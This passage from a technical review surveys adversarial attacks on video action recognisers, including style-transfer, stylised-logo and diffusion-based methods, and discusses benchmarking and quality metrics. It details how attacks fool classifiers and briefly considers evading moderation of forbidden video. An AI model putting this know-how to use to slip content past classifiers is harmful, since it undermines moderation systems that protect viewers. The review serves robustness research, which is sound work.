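2. Each region gets a score that combines its area with its importance to an image classifier, a ResNet-50 that the attacker runs locally. The attack takes the highest-scoring regions until they cover a set share of the frame.
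3. The attack divides a frame from another video in the same way. For a targeted attack, this is the video of class t that the recogniser labels with the most confidence. For an untargeted one, it is a random video from any other class.
4. Each selected region takes on the style of the region with the same rank in the other frame. An extra loss term penalises distortions that would look wrong in a photograph.
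5. A tracking network follows the regions through the clip, so that the new style stays on the same object.
6. The bounded search from StyleFool finishes the attack.

Regions with the same rank may show different kinds of things. For example, a playing field may take its style from a wall, so the result still depends on luck in how regions are matched.

LocalStyleFool's gain over StyleFool is in how the videos look. It averaged 3.45 for naturalness, which closes most of the gap between StyleFool and clean video. On a separate scale for smoothness within and between frames, it scored 3.65, against 3.24 for StyleFool and 3.92 for clean video. In side-by-side comparisons with clean videos, respondents picked only the LocalStyleFool version as real in 34.0% of answers and only the clean one in 37.1%. These are plain averages from one survey, reported without a margin of error.

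LocalStyleFool needed about as many queries as StyleFool. Across three datasets, two recognisers per dataset and both goals, it needed fewer in seven of twelve comparisons and more in the other five. Choosing regions by area alone raised the number of queries by over 12%, so the importance score helps modestly.

Cao and colleagues also counted the clips that succeeded straight after the style transfer. On average, this was slightly over 8% for targeted attacks and 53% for untargeted ones. In the untargeted case, restyling part of the frame with a random video from another class was enough to fool R3D on 81.3% of Kinetics-700 clips, which is hard to explain by careful optimisation.

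### Stylised logos

Another way to avoid green faces is to restyle only an object added to the scene. In *LogoStyleFool*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues put a small restyled logo near a corner of the frame and keep it there throughout the clip. Many broadcasters also display a logo this way, so viewers can take it for an ordinary channel logo.

The attack makes its own style images instead of taking them from videos. It starts from random colours and keeps any small change that raises the probability of class t, until the recogniser labels the enlarged image as t. It then transfers the styles of five such images to real company logos.

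Reinforcement learning chooses how to place the logo. A small network picks a row, a column, a size, a logo and a style, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that choices with high rewards become more likely. For a targeted attack the reward is

R = log p(t | xˢ) − 0.004 · area − 0.2 · d

where xˢ is now the clip with the logo, the area is in pixels, and d is the logo's distance in pixels from the nearest corner. The logos are 24 to 32 pixels wide. With natural logarithms, the largest one must make the target label six times as probable to be worth choosing over the smallest, and moving a logo 10 pixels away from its corner must make it about seven times as probable.

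The last stage adds fine wave patterns inside the logo and keeps those that help the attack. As in StyleFool, this search can be bounded relative to the stylised version, here with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Another version of the attack uses an L-2 limit.

On UCF-101, untargeted attacks with logos covering about 6% of the frame succeeded on 92 to 98% of clips, depending on the recogniser and the norm. Targeted attacks succeeded on only 31 to 58%. Against C3D, placing the logo alone succeeded in 81% of untargeted attacks, with an average of about 1,000 queries, but in only 9% of targeted ones. The final search raised the targeted rate to 49%, using about 26,400 queries per success. StyleFool reached 100% against the same type of network, though with more queries. Limiting the change to a small area therefore makes it harder to obtain a specific label, although the attack is less noticeable.

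In another test, reported in the supplement to *LogoStyleFool* (2023), Cao and colleagues skipped the first stage and used random style images. Untargeted attacks on C3D still succeeded on 96% of clips, and the average number of queries fell from 3,309 to 1,195. Targeted success dropped from 49% to 29%. The optimised style therefore carries useful information about the target class, but untargeted attacks are more efficient without it.

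The supplement also compares the attack with Sparse-RS, which uses patches of random colours. With a patch of the same size, Sparse-RS succeeded on 76% of clips with 4,273 queries, better than the stylised logo. Cao and colleagues reject it because the patch looks unnatural. Styling the logo seems to serve mainly to disguise it, and makes the attack somewhat weaker.

### Faster logo attacks

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, replaced both searches in the logo attack. Their version, the Stylized Logo Attack (SLA), changes square blocks of pixels at random positions and keeps a change if it moves the score the right way. Each trial affects more pixels than before, so the search needs fewer of them. They tested it on 100 correctly classified videos from each of four datasets. Untargeted attacks succeeded on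 95 to 100% of them. The targeted success rates were lower:

| Dataset and recogniser | LogoStyleFool | SLA | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 44% | 65% | 57% |
| UCF-101, I3D | 37% | 55% | 53% |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 46% | 76% | 71% |
| HMDB-51, I3D | 43% | 66% | 74% |
| Kinetics-400, C3D | 22% | 39% | 59% |
| Kinetics-400, I3D | 20% | 33% | 31% |
| Kinetics-700, C3D | 24% | 54% | 54% |
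| Kinetics-700, I3D | 22% | 35% | 34% |

SLA beats LogoStyleFool everywhere in this table, but LogoStyleFool did much better in its own paper, where it succeeded on 69% of clips against I3D on HMDB-51, slightly more than SLA's 66%. SLA's saving in queries is more convincing. It needed 11,510 per success in that setting, compared with 19,584 in the original LogoStyleFool experiment and 20,613 in the repeat. Sparse-RS, which uses patches that aren't designed to look like anything, matches or beats SLA in three of the eight rows.

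Using random style images reduced SLA's targeted success rate against C3D on UCF-101 from 65% to 31%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded on 92% of clips and needed fewer queries than the full method.

Tang and colleagues also ran the user studies that the logo attack lacked, with 100 participants in two groups. One group gave clean and adversarial videos similar ratings for naturalness. The other group watched each attacked video next to its original and judged whether the attack affected the meaning. On each of the three datasets in the survey, participants rated more than half of the attacked videos "very unaffected". This second test comes closer than StyleFool's study to checking whether the original label still applies, although participants knew which video had been attacked and again did not have to name the action.

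In a further survey, logos in a corner scored 4.2 and logos in the centre 2.7 on a scale where 5 means very hard to notice. Corner logos also disturbed viewers less, scoring 2.1 against 3.8 on a scale where 5 is severe. The penalty on distance therefore works as intended. However, the logo stays fixed while the scene moves, and Tang and colleagues accept that this may make it more noticeable in footage with a lot of movement. A logo that follows someone's shirt would be harder to notice, but the attack would have to track the shirt through every frame.

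## Altering frames with a diffusion model

An attacker can use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to redraw small details so that they fit what the frame already shows, instead of restyling the frame after another picture. ReToMe-VA, a 2024 attack by Gao and colleagues, does this. In one example frame, it slightly changes the texture of knitted yarn. They describe it as the first attack to alter videos with a diffusion model. It is a transfer attack, so it needs no queries.

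### From noise to a picture and back

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a picture with random noise in a known proportion, and the network has to predict the noise. Stable Diffusion, the public model that ReToMe-VA uses, does this on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. An encoder produces the latent z₀ from the pixels, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. At noise level t, the mixture is

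z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is the noise. The value of α_t is close to 1 for a nearly clean latent and close to 0 for almost pure noise. Solving for z₀, with the network's prediction ε_θ in place of the true noise, gives an estimate of the clean latent:

ẑ₀ = [ z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t) ] / √α_t

Suppose one value in the latent is 1.0, the noise is 0.5 and α_t is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. A correct noise prediction recovers (1.1 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.0, while a prediction of 0.4 gives 1.075.

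To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, where its estimate is poor, so it removes the noise gradually. DDIM, a common procedure for this, adds slightly less of the predicted noise back to the estimate and then predicts again:

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t)

The early steps settle the layout of the picture, and the later ones fill in detail.

DDIM adds no new random noise during denoising, so it can also run roughly in reverse. DDIM inversion starts from the latent of a real frame and raises the noise level one step at a time, using the noise predicted at each level to approximate the prediction at the next. Denoising the resulting latent nearly reproduces the frame. If the attacker changes that latent first, denoising produces an altered version of the frame.

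Attacks on photographs used this method before attacks on video did. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, credit the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) of 2023 with introducing it. ACA inverts an image all the way to the noisiest code, z_T, and then moves the code in signed gradient steps with momentum, much as a norm-bounded attack moves pixels. Computing the gradient through every denoising step would take a lot of memory, so ACA computes it only at the final output and multiplies it by a constant that approximates the effect of the steps in between.

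*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that minor noise in the code z_T, especially adversarial noise, can make the resulting picture lose its resemblance to the original. In video, the model may also redraw the same object differently in each frame.

### How ReToMe-VA changes a clip

ReToMe-VA starts much later in the denoising process than ACA, when the layout is already in place:

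1. DDIM inversion takes every frame 5 steps up a noise schedule of 20 steps.
2. The attack uses the formula for ẑ₀ to predict the finished frames and runs the surrogate recogniser on them.
3. It adjusts the latents four times to reduce the loss below, then takes one denoising step.
4. It repeats this at the remaining noise levels with 6, 8, 10 and 12 adjustments, which makes 40 in total.

The loss for each adjustment is

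L = −10 · J( G(x̂₀), y ) + 100 · Σⱼ ‖ŝⱼ − sⱼ‖₂²

where x̂₀ is the predicted clip, G is the surrogate, y is the true label and J is the cross-entropy. Reducing L increases the surrogate's error. The other term compares the self-attention maps of the altered latents, ŝⱼ, with those of the originals, sⱼ. These maps record how strongly the diffusion model relates each part of the picture to every other part, so keeping them similar should preserve the frame's structure.

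Predicting the finished frame at every noise level saves memory, because the gradient passes through only one prediction of the diffusion model, and it gives the surrogate something close to a clean clip. The prediction is less accurate at higher noise levels, which is another reason to start late.

These adjustments alone would treat each frame separately. Gao and colleagues connect the frames inside the diffusion model by merging similar tokens, the small patches on which its attention layers operate. If a clip has 16 frames, for example, the attack might pick every fourth one as a reference. It then finds the closest match in the reference frames for each token in the other 12. The half of those tokens with the best matches take on the features of their matches. The attack repeats the procedure among the reference frames until only one is left. In this example, the attention layer then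 processes 8.5 frames' worth of tokens instead of 16, and the model copies each shared result back to every position it came from. A sleeve that looks similar in several frames therefore tends to receive the same new detail in all of them.

Merging also makes each frame's gradient depend on other frames. Gao and colleagues expect the changes to fit the surrogate less closely as a result, and so to transfer better. They tested the components with Slow-50 as the surrogate. Subject consistency is an automated score for how well an object keeps its appearance through a video.

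| Version | Mean success rate | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the whole denoising process | 49.03% | 83.34% |
| Adjustment at each step | 53.17% | 84.10% |
| Adjustment at each step, with merging | 59.25% | 88.03% |

All three versions used 40 adjustments. The success rates include results on Slow-50 itself, so they are higher than the transfer rates below. Merging accounts for most of the gain in consistency and more than half of the gain in success.

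The evidence for two other design choices is weaker. Removing the attention-map term barely changed the measured image quality. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features, rose from 25.63 to 26.46. LPIPS, which compares the features of each altered frame with those of its original, fell from 0.101 to 0.100, a slight improvement.

Gao and colleagues also do not report a fixed schedule with the same total number of adjustments as the rising schedule, which would be eight per step. Four adjustments at every step (20 in total) gave a mean success rate of 44.69% and an FID of 18.86, while twelve (60 in total) gave 70.11% and 33.42. The rising schedule makes 40 adjustments, and its results of 59.25% and 25.63 are only slightly better than the midpoints between those of the two fixed schedules. The ablation does show that an attacker can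 gain considerably more transfer by accepting a larger change to the frames.

### Transfer between recognisers

The main experiment tested nine recognisers on the same 400 Kinetics-400 clips used for the colour attacks. Five served in turn as the surrogate. Gao and colleagues compared ReToMe-VA with TT, the norm-bounded attack that averages gradients over time-shifted copies of a clip, and with image attacks applied frame by frame. The table gives selected results with Slow-50 as the surrogate.

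| Target | TT | SAE | cAdv | ACA | ReToMe-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-101 | 74.00% | 9.00% | 29.00% | 38.50% | 78.50% |
| TPN-50 | 96.50% | 12.75% | 43.25% | 47.75% | 89.50% |
| TPN-101 | 72.00% | 8.50% | 30.00% | 36.00% | 77.00% |
| R(2+1)D-50 | 66.25% | 60.50% | 28.25% | 68.75% | 61.25% |
| VTN | 5.50% | 14.00% | 25.00% | 25.00% | 30.25% |
| Motionformer | 3.50% | 22.25% | 21.50% | 22.50% | 25.25% |
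| TimeSformer | 6.75% | 37.75% | 44.25% | 32.75% | 39.50% |
| Video Swin | 10.75% | 21.25% | 24.25% | 28.25% | 35.50% |
| Mean, as printed | 41.91% | 20.41% | 30.69% | 37.44% | 54.59% |
| Mean, recomputed | 41.91% | 23.25% | 30.69% | 37.44% | 54.59% |

The means cover the eight targets shown and exclude Slow-50. Three of the printed means for this surrogate, those for SAE, ColorFool and NCF, do not match their rows. ColorFool's row averages 18.94%, not the printed 16.62%, and NCF's averages 20.47%, not 18.38%. With VTN as the surrogate, the table gives cAdv a mean of 16.28%, which is the correct mean for ColorFool, but cAdv's row averages 28.16%. These errors do not affect ReToMe-VA's lead, because its means and those of TT and ACA are correct.

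Nearly all of ReToMe-VA's advantage over TT in the overall means comes from the four transformers, on which it averages 32.6% and TT averages 6.6%. On Slow-101 and the two TPN networks, which resemble the surrogate, ReToMe-VA averages 81.7% and TT 80.8%. The size of the gap also depends on the settings, because both attacks transfer better with larger changes, and Gao and colleagues do not state the budget they gave TT.

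Other unrestricted attacks also do fairly well on the transformers. cAdv averages 28.8% and beats ReToMe-VA on TimeSformer. Even SAE, which shifts colours at random, averages 23.8%. Transformers may be sensitive to visible changes in appearance, so some of these successes may depend little on the surrogate's gradient.

ACA's results suggest the same thing. The attack fools the Slow and TPN networks on 24.5% to 30.8% of clips with any of the transformer surrogates, and R(2+1)D-50 on 66% to 69% with any of the five surrogates. Redrawing the frames probably causes many of these errors by itself. Inverting and denoising the clips without the attack loss would test this, but Gao and colleagues report no such control. ReToMe-VA's success varies much more with the surrogate, which suggests that it depends more on optimisation.

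The mean transfer rates for all five surrogates are:

| Surrogate | TT | ACA | ReToMe-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-50 | 41.91% | 37.44% | 54.59% |
| TPN-50 | 35.59% | 35.56% | 44.31% |
| VTN | 31.94% | 35.06% | 44.97% |
| Motionformer | 38.72% | 33.03% | 59.66% |
| TimeSformer | 31.59% | 36.84% | 47.03% |

The last figure for ReToMe-VA follows from its stated lead of 10.19 points over ACA. ReToMe-VA beats TT by an average of 14.16 points across the five surrogates.

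ReToMe-VA's lead over ACA is less clear when the surrogate and target belong to different families. With VTN as the surrogate, ACA does better on all five convolutional networks, though by less than three points on four of them. With TPN-50 as the surrogate, the two attacks do about equally well on the transformers. ReToMe-VA does best with Motionformer as the surrogate, fooling the Slow and TPN networks on 43% to 44% of clips and Video Swin on 64%.

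R(2+1)D-50 is an exception, as ACA consistently beats ReToMe-VA on it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the network's weaker use of time, which would make the connections between frames less useful. But R(2+1)D-50 also fails on 60.5% of clips that SAE recoloured to fool Slow-50, compared with 37.75% for Slow-50 itself. It seems at least as likely that R(2+1)D-50 is generally fragile to changes in appearance.

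### Image quality and smoothness

Gao and colleagues measured frame quality with FID, LPIPS and three networks that rate an image without comparing it with an original. NIMA predicts how people would rate an image's attractiveness, while HyperIQA and TReS predict how they would rate its quality. Higher scores are better on these three networks.

| Clips | FID | LPIPS | NIMA | HyperIQA | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
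| Unaltered | – | – | 5.38 | 50.97 | 59.80 |
| ReToMe-VA | 25.63 | 0.10 | 5.62 | 55.53 | 66.31 |
| ACA | 41.69 | 0.24 | 5.60 | 48.74 | 55.86 |
| ACE | 21.63 | 0.13 | 5.31 | 51.28 | 59.92 |
| tAdv | 36.75 | 0.08 | 5.37 | 49.46 | 57.30 |
| SAE | 57.66 | 0.39 | 5.64 | 49.61 | 57.22 |
| TT | 43.15 | 0.13 | 5.46 | 50.81 | 58.08 |
| ReColorAdv | 50.40 | 0.13 | 5.46 | 50.81 | 58.08 |

TT and ReColorAdv have identical entries in four of the five columns. TT adds noise to individual pixels and ReColorAdv remaps colours, so this is very likely a copying error. Readers cannot tell from the table which attack the numbers belong to, so comparisons with either attack on these measures are unreliable.

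ReToMe-VA comes first or second in every column. Its frames are much closer to the originals than ACA's, as measured by FID and LPIPS. It scores higher than the unaltered clips on the other three measures, perhaps because the diffusion model sharpens compressed footage. A sharper frame may look better but still differ visibly from the original. SAE has the highest NIMA score, even though Gao and colleagues call its colour changes easy to see.

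ReToMe-VA is unusual in combining high transfer with smooth video, though its lead on temporal flickering is small. It has the best score, 93.76%, which corresponds to a mean difference of about 16 steps between neighbouring frames on the 0–255 scale. Next is tAdv, which blends in texture from an image of another class and scores 93.44%, or about 17 steps. tAdv does slightly better on subject consistency, background consistency and a measure that corrects for motion, but its mean transfer rate from Slow-50 is only 10.81%.

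ACA alters frames without any connection between them, and its subject consistency is 75.67%, the lowest of the nine attacks compared, against 88.03% for ReToMe-VA. Gao and colleagues, who made the comparison, give no smoothness scores for TT or for the unaltered clips, so it is unclear how much of the remaining inconsistency comes from ordinary movement.

Gao and colleagues call their clips imperceptible based on automated scores and example frames, but they report no test with viewers. The attack is also slow and uses a lot of memory, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

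### Later work on video and images

Few other attacks on video recognisers use diffusion. *Diffusion Patch Attack With Spatial-Temporal Cross-Evolution for Video Recognition* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) combines a diffusion model with an adversarial patch.

More recent work on video has mostly taken other approaches. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) mixes backgrounds to improve transfer, and Lu and colleagues' attack on public video encoders is norm-bounded. *T2VAttack* (2025) targets the diffusion model itself, trying to disrupt the motion that text-to-video generators produce or the match between a video and its prompt. The 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues includes diffusion only among its defences, so it does not independently test ReToMe-VA's results.

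Research on still images has moved faster, and part of it aims to keep the altered picture closer to the original. Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that optimising resemblance and attack success together often sacrifices one for the other, so their method separates the two goals. It first trains a small set of extra weights so that the diffusion model reproduces the input image reliably, even when the image's latent code contains noise. It then optimises the latent code to fool a surrogate classifier.

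Pan and colleagues, who also work with still images, address the memory problem. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. Their method runs two linked copies of the latent whose updates are exactly reversible, so it can recompute these results instead of storing them. The memory needed for backpropagation then stays constant however many steps the attack covers. They also perturb only the coarse components of the latent, which they expect to improve transfer and leave fewer visible artefacts. Lower memory use would be especially useful for video, where an attack has to update many frames at once.

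Other image attacks give up the original picture. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, generate a new image of one class and, at each denoising step, push it slightly towards the label they want the classifier to give:

x̃_{t−1} = x̄_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log P(target label | x̄_{t−1})

where x̄ is the ordinary denoised image, σ_t sets the scale of the noise at that step and s controls the strength of the push. A reference image is optional. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv had an average success rate of 51.2% on nine other image classifiers, compared with 45.6% for DiffAttack, which alters an existing image.

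*NatADiff* (2025) also reports much better transfer than DiffAttack on images, and attributes DiffAttack's lower transfer partly to requiring its result to stay close to a source image. Dropping that requirement could help an attacker who can use any video with forbidden content, but not someone trying to upload a particular recording, because viewers would no longer get the recording they wanted.

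## How success and naturalness are measured

Two norm-bounded attacks with the same limit are fairly easy to compare. If each may change any colour value by at most 8/255, the one that succeeds more often is more effective within that limit. Unrestricted attacks have no common limit, so one may succeed more often only because it changes the video more. ReToMe-VA, for instance, fooled recognisers more often when Gao and colleagues let it change the frames more.

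Testing at a single perturbation budget or number of iterations can mislead, even when every attack uses the same norm. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers, most of which had some defence, and found that which of two defences looked stronger could change with either setting. They therefore plotted success against the perturbation budget, and again against the number of iterations or queries. Unrestricted attacks can be plotted against iterations or queries in the same way, but the budget plot would need another measure in place of the norm.

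### What a fair comparison has to fix

Testing attacks on video involves choices that don't arise with still images. Plinskiy and colleagues list several, including the length of the clip, the spacing of its frames and the rule that combines clip predictions into a label for the whole video. A perturbation that covers one 16-frame clip may fool a recogniser that receives only that clip but fail against one that averages predictions from ten clips. If two attacks are tested on different clips or with different rules, a difference in their results may come from the sampling.

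A fair comparison also requires testing both attacks on the same videos and counting successes the same way. Dong and colleagues count untargeted successes only over inputs that the classifier first got right, as VCR-Bench does, but they count targeted successes over all inputs. Their untargeted and targeted success rates are therefore not directly comparable, even within one study.

Attacks should also be compared with the same access to the model and the same query limit. An attacker who sees probabilities has an advantage over one who sees only labels, and a higher query limit turns some failures into successes. Query counts leave out the attacker's offline work, so a fair comparison also includes running time. StyleFool, for example, makes no queries during its slow style transfer.

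The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target label. A classifier is probably much easier to fool into labeling a video of someone texting at the wheel as "driving a car" than as "archery". Dong and colleagues draw a random wrong label for each image so that an attacker can't pick easy ones. For a fair comparison, two attacks on the same video should aim for the same label.

Naturalness is the hardest thing to equalise when comparing attacks. Most attacks have a setting that controls their strength, such as ε for a norm-bounded attack, the largest hue shift for SAE or the number of adjustments for ReToMe-VA. Researchers could run each attack at several strengths, have people rate the results, and plot the success rate against the drop in rating from the original videos. This would produce Dong and colleagues' first curve with human judgement in place of the norm, and attacks could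 be compared at the same drop.

The comparisons published with StyleFool, its successors and ReToMe-VA don't match attacks in this way. Musso (2026) comes closer by benchmarking video detectors at matched perceptual distortion, with consistent rules for labelling a whole video. However, its attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a universal perturbation) all make small changes to pixel values, which are the easiest kind to match.

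### Random changes as a control

Even when attacks are matched for naturalness, a control with random changes of the same kind and strength is needed to separate the effect of an attack's search from the classifier's general fragility to such changes. For example, if an optimised recolouring fools a recogniser on 40% of videos and a random recolouring of the same strength fools it on 35%, the main finding is that the recogniser handles unusual colours badly.

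Classifiers make many errors even without an attacker. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested image classifiers on small, natural changes between video frames and found median accuracy drops of 16% and 10% on two datasets. According to an earlier version of the study, human experts had checked that the frames in each set looked alike.

In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023) studied how action recognisers handle shifts that occur in real use, rather than adversarial ones. The University of Central Florida's vision centre (CRCV) now offers altered versions of the usual datasets, called HMDB51-P, UCF101-P and Kinetics400-P. They contain 90 distinct perturbations, according to CRCV's *Advancing Robustness in Visual Perception* (2025). These datasets are useful for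 measuring how fragile models are under ordinary shifts, but a control for a particular attack has to match that attack's type and strength.

With a control in hand, a simple correction is possible. If an attack succeeds on a share A of videos and a random change on a share R, and the attack also fools every video that the random change does, then it fools

(A − R) / (1 − R)

of the videos that survive the random change. In the flickering attack by Pony and colleagues, the optimised universal pattern fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos at the 20% cap and random extremes fooled it on 48.0%, which gives 87%. At the 5% cap, the rates were 26.2% and 12.2%, which gives 16%. The optimisation therefore contributed a great deal at high strength and rather little at low strength.

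The control should also get as many attempts as the attack. If one random recolouring works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of 50 works with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Real attempts on the same video are not independent, because almost no recolouring works on some videos, but repeated attempts still help. NCF draws 500 random recolourings per image and SAE up to 1,000. A single random draw would measure the recogniser's fragility. Comparing the attack with the best of 500 random draws would show what the attacker gains beyond repetition.

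Few studies include such a control. Pony and colleagues include one for their digital attack but not for their lamp attack. Xia and colleagues compared their simulated texture with a plain black one, which controls for covering part of the scene but not for adding a colourful pattern. The robot experiments in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* used a random spotlight as a control. Cao and colleagues tried random style images in StyleFool but still ran the query search afterwards, so their test measures only how much choosing the style helps.

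ReToMe-VA has no such control, and VCR-Bench includes no unoptimised perturbation among its attacks.

### VCR-Bench

VCR-Bench is the closest thing to a common test for attacks on action recognisers. It includes 30 recognisers and 14 attacks, and handles the steps that researchers usually implement separately for each paper. It samples clips by a fixed rule, resizes them as each recogniser requires, combines the predictions into one label per video, and records video quality and running time along with attack success.

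Plinskiy and colleagues ran their main experiments on 100 randomly selected Kinetics-400 videos. White-box attacks ran for 20 iterations with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and black-box attacks ran for 200 iterations. The published results cover 19 of the recognisers. The table shows nine of them, with ASR averaged over attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of videos that a recogniser still labels correctly under attack.

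| Recogniser | Accuracy without attack | ASR | Robust accuracy | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% | 12.53 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% | 12.69 |
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% | 18.86 |
| TimeSformer | 75.18% | 66.06% | 25.52% | 13.30 |
| Video Swin | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% | 13.52 |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% | 16.22 |
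| TPN | 63.12% | 59.63% | 25.48% | 13.38 |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% | 14.72 |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% | 15.66 |

High accuracy on ordinary video doesn't guarantee robustness. UniFormerV2 is the most accurate of the 19 recognisers, yet the attacks succeed on more than two thirds of the videos it originally classified correctly. TAdaFormer is the most robust by a wide margin.

Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that how a recogniser combines evidence over time matters more than its size or general type. They attribute TAdaFormer's resistance to its ability to adapt this step to the video. The explanation is plausible, but the table offers limited support for it, because TSN has the third-lowest ASR even though it only averages separate scores and ignores the order of events.

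TAdaFormer's result may also depend on the iteration limit. Attacks on it ran for an average of 18.86 iterations out of a probable maximum of 20, so many were still running at the limit. More iterations might have raised the ASR. Plinskiy and colleagues also observe that attacks on TAdaFormer distort videos more than attacks on other recognisers do, and infer that fooling it takes a more visible change. Since an attack can stop once it succeeds, longer runs could account for much of the extra distortion.

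Small differences in success rate between recognisers are hard to interpret because the samples are small. With about 75 correctly classified videos, a success rate near 55% for a single attack has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Averaging over attacks reduces this error only somewhat, because the attacks share the same videos.

A single run on 100 videos would give a whole-number percentage, but none of the published accuracies is a whole number. Each row therefore probably combines several runs, perhaps including some with a defence.

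Plinskiy and colleagues describe their attacks as targeted, but their attack success rate (ASR) seems to count any wrong label. In every row of their table, robust accuracy equals accuracy without attack times (1 − ASR), apart from rounding. This would follow if every video that lost its correct label counted as a success. The table therefore may not show how often the attacks produced the target label.

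The results by attack vary much more. These are the rates without any defence, combined across recognisers:

| Attack | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 93.0% | 5.2% |
| Zhang, LPIPS version | 93.0% | 3.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 89.5% | 7.8% |
| AMI-FGSM | 89.2% | 8.0% |
| Korhonen | 87.5% | 9.2% |
| Zhang, DISTS version | 12.6% | 65.0% |
| StAdv | 9.6% | 67.0% |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, and AMI-FGSM is a related method. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on fooling image-quality models. MSU Video Lab's *Methodology of the MSU Metrics Robustness Benchmark* explains that Korhonen's attack multiplies the gradient by a map of local detail, which concentrates the changes in textured regions, where they are harder to see. The Zhang versions differ in their perceptual measure, either LPIPS or DISTS.

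Five attacks nearly always succeed and two nearly always fail, so a recogniser's average attack success rate (ASR), typically between 55% and 75%, describes few individual attacks well.

StyleFool is one of the 14 attacks in the software, but the paper gives no results for it and refers readers to an online leaderboard for detailed results by attack. Of the seven attacks with published results, only StAdv resembles an unrestricted perturbation. The paper therefore does not compare colour or style attacks with norm-bounded ones under its common rules.

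### Why the warping attack may have failed

StAdv moves pixels instead of changing their colours. It optimises a flow field, which gives each pixel a small displacement, so the picture bends slightly. Its attack success rate of 9.6% could mean that video recognisers resist such warping, or that the benchmark ran the attack badly.

General resistance would be surprising, because many video recognisers descend from image networks, and Poursaeed and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple shifts and rotations were enough to fool them. The two Zhang attacks face the same recognisers, but the LPIPS version succeeds on 93.0% of videos and the DISTS version on 12.6%. Since the recognisers are vulnerable to the LPIPS version, the DISTS version probably fails because of its objective or settings. The same could be true of StAdv.

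Twenty iterations may be too few for StAdv to find a good flow field, though they are plenty for I-FGSM. The pixel budget is another possible cause. Plinskiy and colleagues set a budget of 8/255 for white-box attacks in general and don't say whether it applies to StAdv. If it does, StAdv can hardly move anything, because even a one-pixel shift usually changes pixel values by more than that.

Plinskiy and colleagues themselves warn that a robustness result may reflect "under-optimization rather than genuine resistance". Plotting StAdv's success rate against the number of iterations would help to distinguish the two. If the rate rises steadily up to iteration 1,000, 20 iterations were too few. If it levels off near 10% with no pixel budget and with larger displacements, resistance becomes more likely. A random warp of the same size would be a useful control, since it might also fool the recognisers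 on several per cent of videos.

For now, weak optimisation or a tight pixel budget seems a more likely explanation than resistance, so the difference between 93.0% and 9.6% is poor evidence that norm-bounded attacks are stronger than unrestricted ones. The paper also reports distortion by recogniser and not by attack, so readers can't compare how visible the StAdv and I-FGSM changes were.

### Scores that compare pictures

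VCR-Bench records several automated quality scores. The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and the altered video. For values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Adding 0.1 to every pixel value gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 10 · log₁₀(100) = 20 dB. The scene is intact and only slightly brighter, but 20 dB is a poor score. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives 30.1 dB, and the attacks in VCR-Bench average between 42 and 46 dB. PSNR gives a harmless brightness shift the same score as random noise with the same MSE.

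Mean PSNR can be higher than the PSNR calculated from mean MSE. The mean MSE for attacks on TAdaFormer is 15.68 on the 0–255 scale, which corresponds to 36.2 dB, but the mean PSNR in the same row is 41.94 dB. Both can be correct because averaging decibels gives more influence to videos that the attack barely changed.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures. For windows with means μ and μ′, variances σ² and σ′², and covariance c, it is

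SSIM = (2μμ′ + 0.0001)(2c + 0.0009) / ((μ² + μ′² + 0.0001)(σ² + σ′² + 0.0009))

An SSIM score of 1 means the windows are identical. One factor compares brightness, and the other contrast and pattern. A uniform shift in brightness leaves the pattern unchanged, so SSIM penalises it much less than PSNR does. Raising a mid-grey area from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an SSIM of 0.98, but raising a dark one from 0.1 to 0.2 gives only 0.80. Many programs calculate SSIM from brightness alone, so some changes of hue barely affect the score.

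A motionless clip of a flat, untextured surface shows how these scores can differ from viewers' judgements. The table also includes VBench's flickering score, which falls as neighbouring frames differ more. SSIM uses only brightness.

| Change | PSNR | SSIM | Flickering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey becomes 0.1 brighter in every frame | 20.0 dB | 0.98 | 100% |
| Mid-grey rises and falls by 8/255 in alternate frames | 30.1 dB | 0.998 | 93.7% |
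| Dull red (200, 100, 100) becomes dull green (100, 200, 100) in every frame | 9.9 dB | 0.98 | 100% |

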